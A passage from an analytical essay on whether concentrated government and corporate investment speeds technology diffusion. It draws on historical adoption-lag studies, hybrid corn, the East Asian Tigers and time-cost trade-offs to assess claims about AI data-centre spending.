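# Does concentrated state and corporate investment speed up technology adoption?

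## What it means to shorten an adoption timeline

Technology diffusion, the spread of an invention from its first users to the rest of an economy, usually takes decades. Electric power, the telephone and the personal computer each existed for many years before most households had them, and economists took even longer to find their effects in national statistics. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, puts the average delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country at 41 years.

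Governments and large companies have often tried to speed up adoption by spending heavily. Investment is concentrated when a government or a few firms direct large sums at one technology over a short period. Examples include South Korea's drive into heavy industry in the 1970s and the programmes that extended power lines to American farms from the 1930s. The largest current example is the construction of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). It accounts for much of the $381 billion that five American firms spent on capital projects in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Many forecasts of how fast AI will spread assume that spending on this scale shortens the timeline.

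### The claim and its premises

In *AI*, an article for investors, the fund manager Lachlan Hughes argues that the personal computer took about 20 years to run its course and that AI could take five. His reason is that a handful of firms now bear a cost that once fell on millions of buyers, and anyone with a laptop can rent what those firms build. In a submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) estimated that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years. China's central government, the State Council (2025), has set a target for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

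For any of these versions to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Adoption is slow because of limits that money can relax, such as scarce equipment or high prices.
2. Concentrated money relaxes those limits sooner than many separate buyers would have done, each spending when it suited them.
3. Relaxing the limits brings forward productive use, and not only purchase.
4. AI resembles the earlier technologies for which this happened.

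Hughes gives four reasons why AI should spread faster than the computer did, and only one of them concerns concentrated investment. The others are that AI needs no new hardware on the user's desk, that cloud computing already reaches nearly every office, and that AI agents do tasks themselves, so workers need little training. If those three are right, AI would spread quickly under almost any pattern of spending. A defender of concentrated investment could fairly reply that it built the cloud, but that happened in an earlier boom and doesn't show what the present one adds.

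His evidence of speed is also weaker than it looks. He compares a figure of about 25% for computers at work, three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, with about 40% for generative AI two years after its launch. But the 40% covers use anywhere, including at home. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ran national surveys, found that 23% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week in late 2024. Counting from each product's mass-market launch, they concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC and was ahead only in overall use. A good part of this uptake also came before the investment surge that is supposed to explain it, since capital spending by the five big firms stayed flat at roughly $150 billion a year through 2022 and 2023.

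The comparison with earlier technologies usually rests on the idea of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and AI's backers place AI in the same class. Membership in this class is a reason to expect a large effect eventually, but also a delay, because buyers still have to work out what to do with the technology, and no supplier can do that for all of them.

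### The stages of adoption

"Adoption" can refer to several different things, which happen at different times. The personal computer shows how far apart they can lie.

Invention came first: hobbyists could buy kits in the mid-1970s. The adoption lag is the number of years between invention and first real use in a given country. Vietnam had as many PCs per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, according to Fink and colleagues, a gap of 14 years. (That figure mixes late arrival with slow build-up afterwards, and isolating the adoption lag proper takes a statistical model.)

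Spread is the rise in the share of possible users who have the technology at all, which economists call the extensive margin. The share of U.S. households with a computer rose from 8.2% in 1984 to 15.0% in 1989, 22.9% in 1993, 36.6% in 1997, 51.0% in 2000 and 61.8% in 2003, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010).

Intensity of use, or the intensive margin, is how much adopters do with a technology. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* reports that in 1984, 59% of adults who used a computer at home said they were still learning how, and most stuck to a few tasks such as word processing and games. A subsidy large enough to put a computer in every American home that year would have raised spread, the share of homes with one, from 8% to 100%, but many of the new users would have been beginners.

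Payoff, the measurable gain in output or productivity, came last. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This is partly because firms first have to reorganise around a new technology, and measured productivity can dip while they do, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

The same gaps are already visible for AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, AI assisted with 6.3% of all work hours, and users reported time savings equal to 2.2% of hours. Any single percentage given for AI adoption therefore depends on which measure is used.

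### The logistic curve and three ways to compress it

The spread of a technology usually follows an S-shape: slow at first, fastest in the middle, slow again as the last users come in. Economists describe it with the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t0)))

Here t is the year and K is the ceiling, the share of possible users who will ever adopt. The midpoint t0 is the year the share reaches half the ceiling, and b sets how steep the curve is. The share equals 10% of the ceiling when e^(−b(t − t0)) is 9, and 90% when it is 1/9. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling therefore takes 2 × ln 9 / b years, or about 4.4/b. That is 14.6 years at b = 0.3 and 7.3 years at b = 0.6.

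"Compressing" the timeline can mean changing any of the three quantities, and the results differ:

- An earlier start moves the whole curve to the left. If t0 falls five years sooner, every milestone arrives five years sooner, but the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling still takes as long as before.
- A steeper slope shortens the climb. If the 10% point stays where it was and b doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the 90% point arrives 7.3 years earlier.
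- A higher ceiling brings forward any fixed milestone without making the curve steeper. With b at 0.3 and the midpoint unchanged, a technology with a ceiling of 60% reaches half of all possible users 5.4 years after the midpoint. With a ceiling of 90% it gets there after 0.7 years.

Fitting the curve to the computer figures for 1984 and 2003, with a ceiling of 80% of households, gives b of about 0.18 and a climb of about 25 years. The fit is loose, since the curve predicts 29% of households in 1993 and the true figure was 22.9%. Adoption was slower than the curve at first and then faster, probably because the internet gave people a better reason to buy a computer. Home internet access rose from 18.0% of households in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000.

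The three quantities can have separate causes, and hybrid corn is the classic example. Breeders make it by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded some 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to each American state and crop-reporting district to explain regional differences by start, slope and ceiling. The start depended on supply, because breeders had to develop a new hybrid for each locality. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) showed that they went first to the places with the largest markets for seed. Parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948.

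The slope depended on demand, because after the first few years farmers could generally get the seed. They switched faster where switching earned them more per farm. Profit also determined the ceiling. Most of the Corn Belt reached nearly 100%, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas stopped at 30 to 60%, because hybrids lost money there except on the better or irrigated land. On this account, more money for breeding would have given Alabama an earlier start, but it would have made the curve steeper only if it also produced hybrids that were more profitable for Alabama's farmers.

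The logistic curve is a good description of how many people have a technology but a poor guide to how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the S-shape disappears once the data include intensity of use.

### What money can buy

Money can act on an adoption timeline through four channels.

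Investment can shorten an adoption timeline most directly by expanding supply and infrastructure, such as factories, power lines, seed and data centres. Investors in AI mostly have this channel in mind. Asset managers at Goldman Sachs, for example, describe the industry's growth as constrained by the available computing power. Investment does expand supply, but with delays. The consultancy McKinsey reports that AI's tightest limit was chips in 2023 and has since become electricity, and that the median new American power plant now takes about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to producing commercial output.

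Investment can also lower the price users pay, through subsidies or through suppliers who accept losses. How much this speeds adoption depends on why people haven't adopted the technology already. In 2003, 39% of American households without internet access said they did not need it or were not interested, 23% said it was too expensive, and another 23% said they had no adequate computer (Day, Janus and Davis, 2005, *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*). If these answers are taken at face value, cheaper access would have done little for the largest group. But price may matter more than the answers suggest, since 95% of families with incomes of $100,000 or more owned a computer, compared with 41% of those below $25,000. Some people who say they are not interested might become interested at a lower price.

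A third use of money is to coordinate adopters when each one's gain depends on what others do. Shops have little reason to install card readers until customers carry cards, and customers have little reason to carry cards until shops accept them. A government can get both to adopt by paying both sides for a while, or by setting a standard and buying products that meet it. If lack of coordination was what held adoption back, the support can later end without adoption falling.

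The last channel is complements, meaning the skills, work routines, building layouts, data and rules that a technology needs before it becomes worthwhile. Complements are the hardest to buy because much of the work happens inside the adopting organisation. In McKinsey's mid-2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in some part of the business. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned work around it. Even hybrid corn, a seemingly simple change of seed, needed synthetic fertiliser, denser planting and tractors to reach its full yield.

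The State Council's plan uses all four channels: national computing networks, affordable computing for everyone, common standards backed by public procurement, and training and datasets. Private spending on data centres works almost entirely by increasing supply, which in turn lowers prices. Whether that is enough to speed up adoption depends on what is limiting users at the time.

### What a fair test needs

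A technology that spread quickly after a burst of spending might have spread just as quickly without it. A fair test compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the investment. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it from places, firms or periods that the money did not reach.

Griliches explained the S-curve of hybrid corn adoption by profit. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption*, re-examined the Iowa field trials and agreed that hybrids nearly always yielded more, but he argued that in 1936 the advantage was not yet clear enough to justify the switch economically. Farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year because they could not save and replant it. Sutch credits the early adoption to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who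 had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it. Other farmers switched after the droughts of 1934 and 1936, in which one hybrid held up well. Profit, the government campaign and drought could each help explain the S-curve, and its shape cannot show which was responsible.

Sutch also compares corn with other crops and finds that yields of cotton, wheat, tobacco, oats, potatoes and barley turned upward in much the same way as corn yields, which began a long climb in the late 1930s, and at about the same time. He attributes the common rise to cheap synthetic fertiliser, though agronomists commonly credit hybrids for the rise in corn yields. Much of the payoff credited to one technology may therefore come from another that arrived at about the same time.

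Apart from a missing counterfactual, three errors tend to make concentrated investment look more effective than it was.

Investors and governments often back technologies that are about to take off anyway. Seed companies entered the most profitable corn districts first, and farmers there would have switched to hybrids fastest in any case, so a simple comparison of districts would make early investment look like the cause of rapid spread. Spending that happened for reasons unrelated to expected adoption makes a better test. The public experiment stations of Minnesota and Wisconsin did far more hybrid research than the importance of corn in their states would predict, and hybrids moved north faster than south. Griliches thought the stations deserved part of the credit, but northern seed markets were also larger, so this test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the research.

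People also remember successes better than failures. Hughes supports his case with railways, electrification and cloud computing, all of which spread nearly everywhere. A fair sample would include programmes that disappointed and the disappointing parts of programmes that did well overall. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that an earlier Chinese industrial plan expanded manufacturing substantially but had more mixed results in aviation and integrated circuits.

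The third error is to count purchases as use, and targets encourage it. The same centre points out that China's AI plan gives no guidance on how officials will measure penetration. A ministry can reach 70% far more easily by counting devices sold than by counting work done with them. The definition of adoption alone can change the figure greatly. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a Census Bureau survey in which about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten came about half a year later, but from a different question and a different sample, spanning 97 countries. Either number could be the baseline for a claim that investment sped up adoption, and the two would lead to very different conclusions.

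## How long technologies have taken to spread

Nobody recorded the year each country first put telephones or tractors to real use, so economists estimate it from annual statistics that are much easier to find, such as the number of telephones installed or the amount of steel or electricity produced.

The simplest way to measure a country's lag in using a technology is to count the years since the United States had the same use per person. By this measure, Vietnam was 14 years behind on PCs. Uruguay was 41 years behind on electricity in 1990, and Spain was 13 years behind on PCs in 2002, according to Comin and Mestieri's *Technology Diffusion* (2014). These lags reflect both how late a technology arrived and how little it was used, and investment that fixes one may not affect the other.

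### Working back to a date of arrival

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, separate the two by looking at the shape of each country's usage curve. A longer draft of the same article, Comin and Hobijn (2008), sets out the method in full. Leaving out the error term, the equation is:

m = a + y + b·t + c·[0.3·ln(t − v − D) − 0.7·(y − l)]

- m is the logarithm of usage, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of cars in a country.
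- a is a constant for each technology in each country. It sets how high the curve sits.
- y is the logarithm of GDP, since larger economies use more of everything.
- t is the year, and b is a steady trend that all countries share.
- v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived.
- c sets how strongly the curve bends, and is also the same for all countries.
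- y − l is the logarithm of GDP per person. It stands in for wages, which raise the cost of producing anything with the technology.

The adoption lag appears only inside the logarithm. A logarithm rises as much between the first year and the tenth as between the tenth and the hundredth, so usage climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens towards the common trend. This happens because the model treats a technology as a stream of improved versions. A country that has just started using the technology goes from a few versions to many in a short time, but decades later one more version makes little difference.

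At equal incomes, a country whose usage is climbing steeply and levelling off quickly must have started recently, while one on a nearly straight path started long ago. The amount a country uses does not affect the estimated date, because the constant a accounts for it. For steam and motor ships, the method dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan's date is later than Argentina's even though Japan had more tonnage.

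These dates are the best fit to a whole curve, so they aren't necessarily the year of the first ship. Robert Fulton, for example, was already running a commercial steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. Comin and Hobijn also assume that the curve bends the same way everywhere, so they estimate b and c from American data and apply them to all other countries. That assumption has held up fairly well. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, let the bend differ between countries and could not reject a common bend in 94% of cases.

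### Four decades on average, and falling

The published article covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 45 years. The 2008 draft reports an average of 47 years and a median of 35. The oldest technologies raise the average. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample.

Fink and colleagues applied a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, wind and solar power and electric cars. Their overall average was 41 years, but individual technologies ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks.

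| Technology | Year the clock starts | Mean lag in years, Comin and Hobijn (2008 draft) | Mean lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 28 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 16 | 14 |
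| Solar power | 1954 | – | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | – | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 |

The abstract of the 2026 paper gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the paper's results include only two that recent, 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The average lag across countries for all technologies invented since 1950 is about 16.5 years, so the abstract may have mislabeled its figure. As a baseline for AI, 15 years would be about three times too high.

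In the 2008 draft, for every ten years later a technology was invented, countries took 4.3 fewer years on average to adopt it. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950. If a government backed a technology invented in 1970 and it arrived 13 years sooner after its invention than a comparable one from 1940, the trend alone would account for the improvement. The postwar decades had far more state planning and foreign aid than the nineteenth century, and the chart shows no visible change in the trend when they begin. With only 15 technologies on the chart, though, a modest change would be easy to miss.

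### Why the fall may look steeper than it was

Part of the decline depends on which year researchers count from. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, long before panels were cheap enough for ordinary power supply. They date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although battery cars were on city streets around 1900. Counting from 1900 would give a lag of more than a century, while counting from the first modern mass-market models would give a lag of a few years. The 37-year estimate also ends in 2010, the first year of their electric-car data, so it may reflect when the data start more than anything about the cars.

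The count for mobile networks starts at commercial launch, which was in Finland in 1991 for 2G, Japan in 2001 for 3G and Norway in 2009 for 4G. The count for mobile phones starts at the first call in 1973, years before anyone could buy one. Some of the drop from 14 years for mobile phones to 2 years for 4G therefore comes from a change in what counts as invention.

A second problem is that recent technologies haven't had time to show long lags. 4G launched in 2009 and the data stop in 2023, so no country could have a lag above 14 years. The limit is tighter in the 2008 draft, because the data end in 2003 and Comin and Hobijn required more than ten annual observations for each country. To be in the internet sample, a country had to be using it by about 1993, ten years after the date from which lags are measured. Only 60 of the 166 countries qualified, and their average lag of 8 years leaves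 out nearly all late adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito gave a similar warning about their own comparisons with the United States in *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006).

Missing late adoptions can't explain the whole decline in lags. Rich countries have now adopted almost every technology on the list, so few late adoptions are missing from their data, yet Comin and Mestieri (2017) still find that lags in Western countries fall by 0.76% for each year later that a technology was invented. The long-run acceleration is probably real, but the estimates for the newest technologies, which are closest in time to AI, are the least reliable.

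Both teams also discard estimates that are too imprecise or that date adoption more than ten years before invention. This leaves 836 of 1,278 technology-country pairs in the 2008 draft and 1,275 of 2,233 in the 2026 paper. For 2G, 87 of 110 countries are excluded. Comin and Hobijn attribute the discarded estimates to noisy data, series that begin long after adoption, and curves that bend the wrong way after events such as civil wars. Older technologies in poor countries are the most likely to be missing. Those technologies took the longest to arrive, so the remaining estimates probably understate poor countries' average lags.

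### Earlier arrival, unequal use

In Comin and Hobijn's model, each extra year of adoption lag across all technologies lowers a country's income per person by about 2%, and differences in these lags account for at least a quarter of the income gaps between countries.

But earlier arrival hasn't brought equal use. Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that adoption lags have converged between Western and other countries, while intensity of use has diverged. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag is 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. After allowing for income, non-Western countries use a technology at 47% of the Western level on average. That relative level falls by 0.5% for each year later that the technology was invented, so it is about 40% lower for a technology invented a century later.

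The paper defines intensity as the height at which a country's curve settles, so it reflects both how widely a technology spreads and how much each adopter uses it. A growth model that includes the trends in both arrival time and intensity reproduces about three quarters of the widening in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival accounts for much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity accounts for most of it in the twentieth. The paper doesn't try to explain why intensity diverged, so the result doesn't show that a lack of money held poorer countries back. It does mean that a programme can bring a technology in early and still miss most of the gain.

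Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the advanced level, close to the older estimate. They also find that the divergence has reversed for technologies invented after 1990, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced level for 4G. That reversal depends on three generations of mobile network, which are measured by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. For digital technologies measured by devices or users, developing economies still lag, at 50% of the advanced level for personal computers, 44% for the internet and 43% for mobile phones. Network operators' investment pays directly for coverage, so it is not surprising that coverage has converged faster than use.

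ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022 because the internet was already in place, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). Fink and colleagues report that the American share of worldwide traffic fell from more than 70% at launch to about 25% within a month. The adoption lag, the measure this literature estimates most carefully, was therefore close to zero for generative AI even before most of the current data-centre spending. Investment can still affect how many people use AI, how much they use it and what they gain.

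### Technologies differ more than countries do

If national policy mainly determined when technologies were adopted, some countries should be consistently early and others consistently late. Comin and Hobijn checked this by treating each lag as the sum of an average for the technology, an average for the country, and a remainder, and then calculating how much of the variation in lags each part accounts for.

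| Share of the variation in lags | Comin and Hobijn (2008 draft) | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 54% | 44% |
| Country | 18% | 14% |
| Overlap between the two | 11% | 14% |
| Unexplained | 17% | 28% |

(The overlap arises because the data cover different technologies in different countries. Fink and colleagues' text describes their 28% as overlap, but the figures in their table add up only if it is the unexplained part.)

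Knowing which technology is involved helps more in guessing an adoption lag than knowing which country is adopting it. Differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation in lags, and that share reflects income, schooling, institutions and geography as well as policy. National policy therefore appears to have had little effect on lags in the past, though this does not rule out a larger effect in future.

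The country share doesn't set an upper limit on what policy or investment could do, because it captures only what makes a country early or late to adopt technologies in general. South Korea's subsidies to heavy industry in the 1970s, for example, aimed at particular technologies. Most of the effect of a targeted programme like this would be counted as unexplained variation, along with measurement error.

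If a few large firms spent enough to bring a technology to every country ten years earlier, the calculation would also attribute the whole effect to the technology, because its average adoption lag would fall by ten years while countries' positions relative to one another stayed the same. This case matters most for AI, where a handful of firms build capacity and sell it across borders.

A variance split describes only the variation that has occurred. If few governments had ever made a serious push, policy would account for a small share of past differences even if such pushes worked very well.

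The spread of some individual technologies suggests that national choices may matter. The WIPO report finds that genetically modified cotton reached 80% of cropland in about ten years in the United States and in five in South Africa, partly because South Africa streamlined its approvals. That rule change cost little, and South African farmers may also have gained from seeing American results first. Nuclear power, which a state-owned utility built in France, reached 1% of the French market within 20 years, while solar panels took more than half a century to reach a comparable point. But 1% is a small share, and the two technologies differ in too many ways to credit the French state with the difference.

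### Japan and the four Tigers

Japan was far behind other rich countries in adopting new technologies until the Meiji Restoration of the 1860s, when a new government set out to industrialise the country. It adopted steamships 5 years earlier than the world average, while other rich countries adopted them 50 years earlier. By the time of the telephone and electricity, Japan was slightly ahead of those countries, and it adopted oxygen steelmaking, a faster process dating from 1950, about 5 years before them. Its income per person was 42% of the rich-country average in 1870 and 26% above it by 1980.

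Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan (the East Asian Tigers) made a similar jump later. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the Tigers adopted the telephone 25 years later than the average country, behind both Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, and passenger aviation 19 years later, behind Latin America. They adopted personal computers, mobile phones and the internet within two years of the rich countries.

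Steel is the exception. Oxygen steelmaking also dates from 1950, but the two Tigers with usable data adopted it about ten years after other rich countries. People and firms could import computers and phones and start using them, whereas a modern steelworks is a large fixed investment that someone in the country has to finance and learn to run. Steel may therefore be a better guide to how the Tigers fared when adoption was hard.

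The Tigers' lag in adopting computers nearly disappeared, but nearly every country's lag shrank. Sub-Saharan African countries with usable data adopted computers at the same time as the Tigers and the internet only two years later. Early adoption therefore can't be what set the Tigers apart. A more likely difference is how much they used these technologies. In 1950 Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea produced as much electricity per person as the United States had 42 to 48 years earlier. By 2002, Comin and colleagues found, they were zero to five years behind the United States in computers per person, whereas most countries that had been similarly far behind on electricity in 1950 were still well behind on computers.

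Singapore did not adopt personal computers, the internet or mobile phones sooner than Hong Kong, although its government steered investment heavily and Hong Kong's mostly left it to private firms. The economist Alwyn Young had argued that Singapore moved into electronics and services faster than Hong Kong, too fast for its workers to master older technologies. Comin and Hobijn reasoned that if so, Singapore should have been quicker to adopt the computers and networks those industries rely on. But both adopted personal computers in 1987 and the internet in 1990, and Hong Kong had mobile phones in 1984, three years before Singapore.

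This is evidence that quick adoption doesn't require an interventionist state, at least for goods that are easy to import. It's weaker evidence that intervention achieved nothing, because both places were small, open trading ports, and a policy meant to get factories to make electronics doesn't necessarily change how soon offices use them.

### Aid, finance and the missing data on spending

None of these datasets records spending on adoption, so they can't be used to test directly whether concentrated investment shortens adoption lags, though two related studies come closer.

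Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth*, used a similar method to study American aid after the Second World War, covering 10 technologies and 39 countries. The United States announced the Marshall Plan for Western Europe in 1947, added a technical assistance programme in 1949 and extended technical help to Japan in 1955. The assistance consisted largely of sending American specialists abroad and bringing foreign specialists to see how American plants worked. Compared with other countries, recipients shortened their adoption lags for newer technologies by about 4 years on average, roughly as much as lags ordinarily shorten in a decade, but lags for older technologies got longer. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper defines newer technologies as those invented less than a century before the war ended.

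Comin and Hobijn think this contrast points to the transfer of knowledge, because better government or freer trade would have sped up old and new technologies alike. The contrast remains when they allow for fixed differences between countries, but they say it doesn't prove causation. At least one other explanation would produce the same contrast. The war destroyed or dismantled about a quarter of the capital stock in Germany and Japan, and a country that has to replace its equipment will tend to buy the newest kind, with or without advice from Americans. Even if the aid caused the whole contrast, the study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the know-how.

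Comin and Nanda (2018), in *Financial Development and Technology Diffusion*, studied private finance and the spread of 16 technologies in 17 countries from 1870 to 2000. Deeper financial markets sped up the spread of technologies that needed the most capital, but only in the years close to invention. They found no such advantage in the later stages of diffusion or in countries that adopted late. They suggest that local finance helps pay for experiments while people are still working out what a new technology is good for.

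## The cost of going faster

Comin and Nanda's result suggests that more money can speed up adoption while a technology is still new. However, each further month saved usually costs more than the last. Many users also have good reasons to wait for a cheaper or better version, however fast suppliers move.

### Why each month saved costs more than the last

A team can shorten a development project by adding people, though each extra person contributes less than the one before. It can overlap stages, starting one before the previous one has produced all its information. Or it can pursue several designs at once, expecting to need only one. Economists call the resulting relationship between a project's length and its cost the time-cost trade-off.

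Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out the effect of pursuing several designs. Suppose a team has N possible approaches, each of which takes one period, costs the same amount and fails with probability q. The chance that at least one works is 1 − q^N. With ten approaches and a 20% chance of success for each, that comes to 89%, whether the team runs them together or one after another. But a team that runs them one after another can stop at the first success and save the cost of the rest. Applying Scherer's formulas to four schedules gives the following, with the cost of one approach as the unit:

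| Schedule | Expected length (periods) | Expected cost | Cost per period saved, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.46 | 4.46 | – |
| Two at a time | 2.48 | 4.96 | 0.25 |
| Five at a time | 1.33 | 6.64 | 1.5 |
| All ten at once | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.3 |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves a lot of time for the money, but going from five to ten is very expensive. If the team also learns from each failure, trying approaches in sequence becomes even more attractive.

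Scherer's rule is to move along this curve, compressing the schedule, until the gain from finishing one period sooner equals the extra cost. The atomic bomb is the extreme case. In 1942 the American authorities backed five ways of producing bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production (Scherer 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*). The apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing a single method early could easily have been a mistake.

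Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, described a broader version of this effect, which they called time compression diseconomies. They argued that firms struggle to copy a successful rival partly because know-how and reputation build up through steady spending. A firm can double its spending overnight, but it can't double its know-how or reputation that quickly. They expected a research programme that spends twice as much a year for half as long to end up with less know-how than the slower one. They cited studies from the 1960s as evidence and offered no new data.

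A simple formula shows how costs grow. Suppose spending x a year for T years yields T·x^a units of know-how, where a is below 1 because of diminishing returns. The total cost of reaching a fixed level is then proportional to T^(1 − 1/a). If a is 0.7, halving the time raises the total bill by about 35%. If a is 0.5, it doubles the bill. (These values are only illustrations.)

### Is speed always expensive?

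The evidence is more mixed than the theory. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied the trade-off between development time and cost for 29 product innovations. They relied on managers' estimates because a firm develops each product only once, so nobody can observe what developing it faster would have cost.

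*The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom that built up experience faster had lower success rates. The difference was larger among clinics that mainly treated complex cases. This evidence bears more directly on adoption than evidence from research projects does, because clinics are users learning to apply a technique, and those that treated more patients sooner learned less from each one.

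Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimate that about 88% of 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 would have cost less if the firms had built them faster, with an average saving of $6.3 million for finishing one month sooner. The other 12% showed time compression diseconomies, meaning that building them faster would have cost more. Some of the estimated saving might reflect problems such as design errors, which tend to make projects both late and over budget, rather than the effect of slowness itself.

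These results are compatible if the curve of cost against project length is U-shaped. Offices, managers and idle equipment cost money for as long as a project runs, so speeding up a slow project saves money until it reaches the cheapest length. Shortening it further raises the cost. Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest, and he was right about projects that would otherwise run well past their cheapest length.

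An example by the economist Richard Nelson, which Scherer reworks, shows that speeding up development can lower its cost at first and then raise it. The Air Force wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design will be easy to finish. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two built in parallel, the figures fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, because a second prototype improves the odds of finding an easy design. A third adds about $3 million and saves about four months, and a fourth adds almost $6 million and saves under three. Nelson didn't consider a cheaper plan, which is to build another prototype only if the last one disappoints. With up to three tries, its expected cost is $80.4 million and its expected time is 65.7 months. So the second parallel prototype saves money only compared with committing to a single prototype. Compared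 with building them one at a time, it costs $7.6 million more and saves about 15 months.

Concentrated investment may at first speed up adoption cheaply where firms or ministries have been slow. Saving another month will cost far more in a programme that is already running at full speed.

### Why sensible buyers wait

Suppose a machine costs 100 now and 80 next year, and earns its owner 15 a year. Buying now earns an extra 15 but costs an extra 20, so the owner gains 5 by waiting a year, even though buying today would be profitable.

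*A diffusion based approach to policy intervention* (Stoneman, 2009) gives the general rule that a firm should buy when the yearly gain covers the interest on the price plus the fall in price expected over the year. If a machine's price is 100 and is expected to fall to 80 within a year, a buyer facing 5% interest needs a gain of 5 + 20 = 25 a year to buy now. Firms that gain the most buy first, and others follow as the price falls and levels off. Adoption is therefore gradual even if every firm knows about the machine from the start.

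Buyers hold back when they expect a better version soon, just as they do when they expect a lower price. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued this in 1976, and Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for it. As the economic historian Paul David points out in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, a credible promise of faster innovation can therefore delay adoption, because buyers fear that what they buy now will soon be obsolete. If a burst of research spending convinces everyone that next year's machine will cost 70 instead of 80, the gain from waiting rises from 5 to 15.

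Uncertainty is a separate reason to wait. Suppose a system costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 60, with equal odds, and the firm will know which in a year. On average the system is worth 105, so buying now gains 5. A firm that waits buys only if the system is worth 150, so it gains 50 half the time, or 25 on average. Waiting is better unless the system would earn more than 20 in the first year. This difference of 20 is the option value of delay, and it depends on the purchase being hard to undo. If the firm could return the system for a full refund, it could buy at once and learn at no risk. A trial period or a rental contract can therefore speed up adoption without lowering the price.

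Old equipment adds to the delay. A paid-off plant that still covers its running costs can compete with a better new one that has to repay its construction. David says this is largely why the British soda industry kept using the outdated Leblanc process in the late nineteenth century, while the superior Solvay process spread slowly. He also reports that in Mansfield's study of 12 process innovations in American coal, steel, brewing and railways, 9 took ten years or more to reach all the major firms, and 5 of those took more than 20 years. David doubts that sluggish managers are the main cause of such lags.

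### What a subsidy changes

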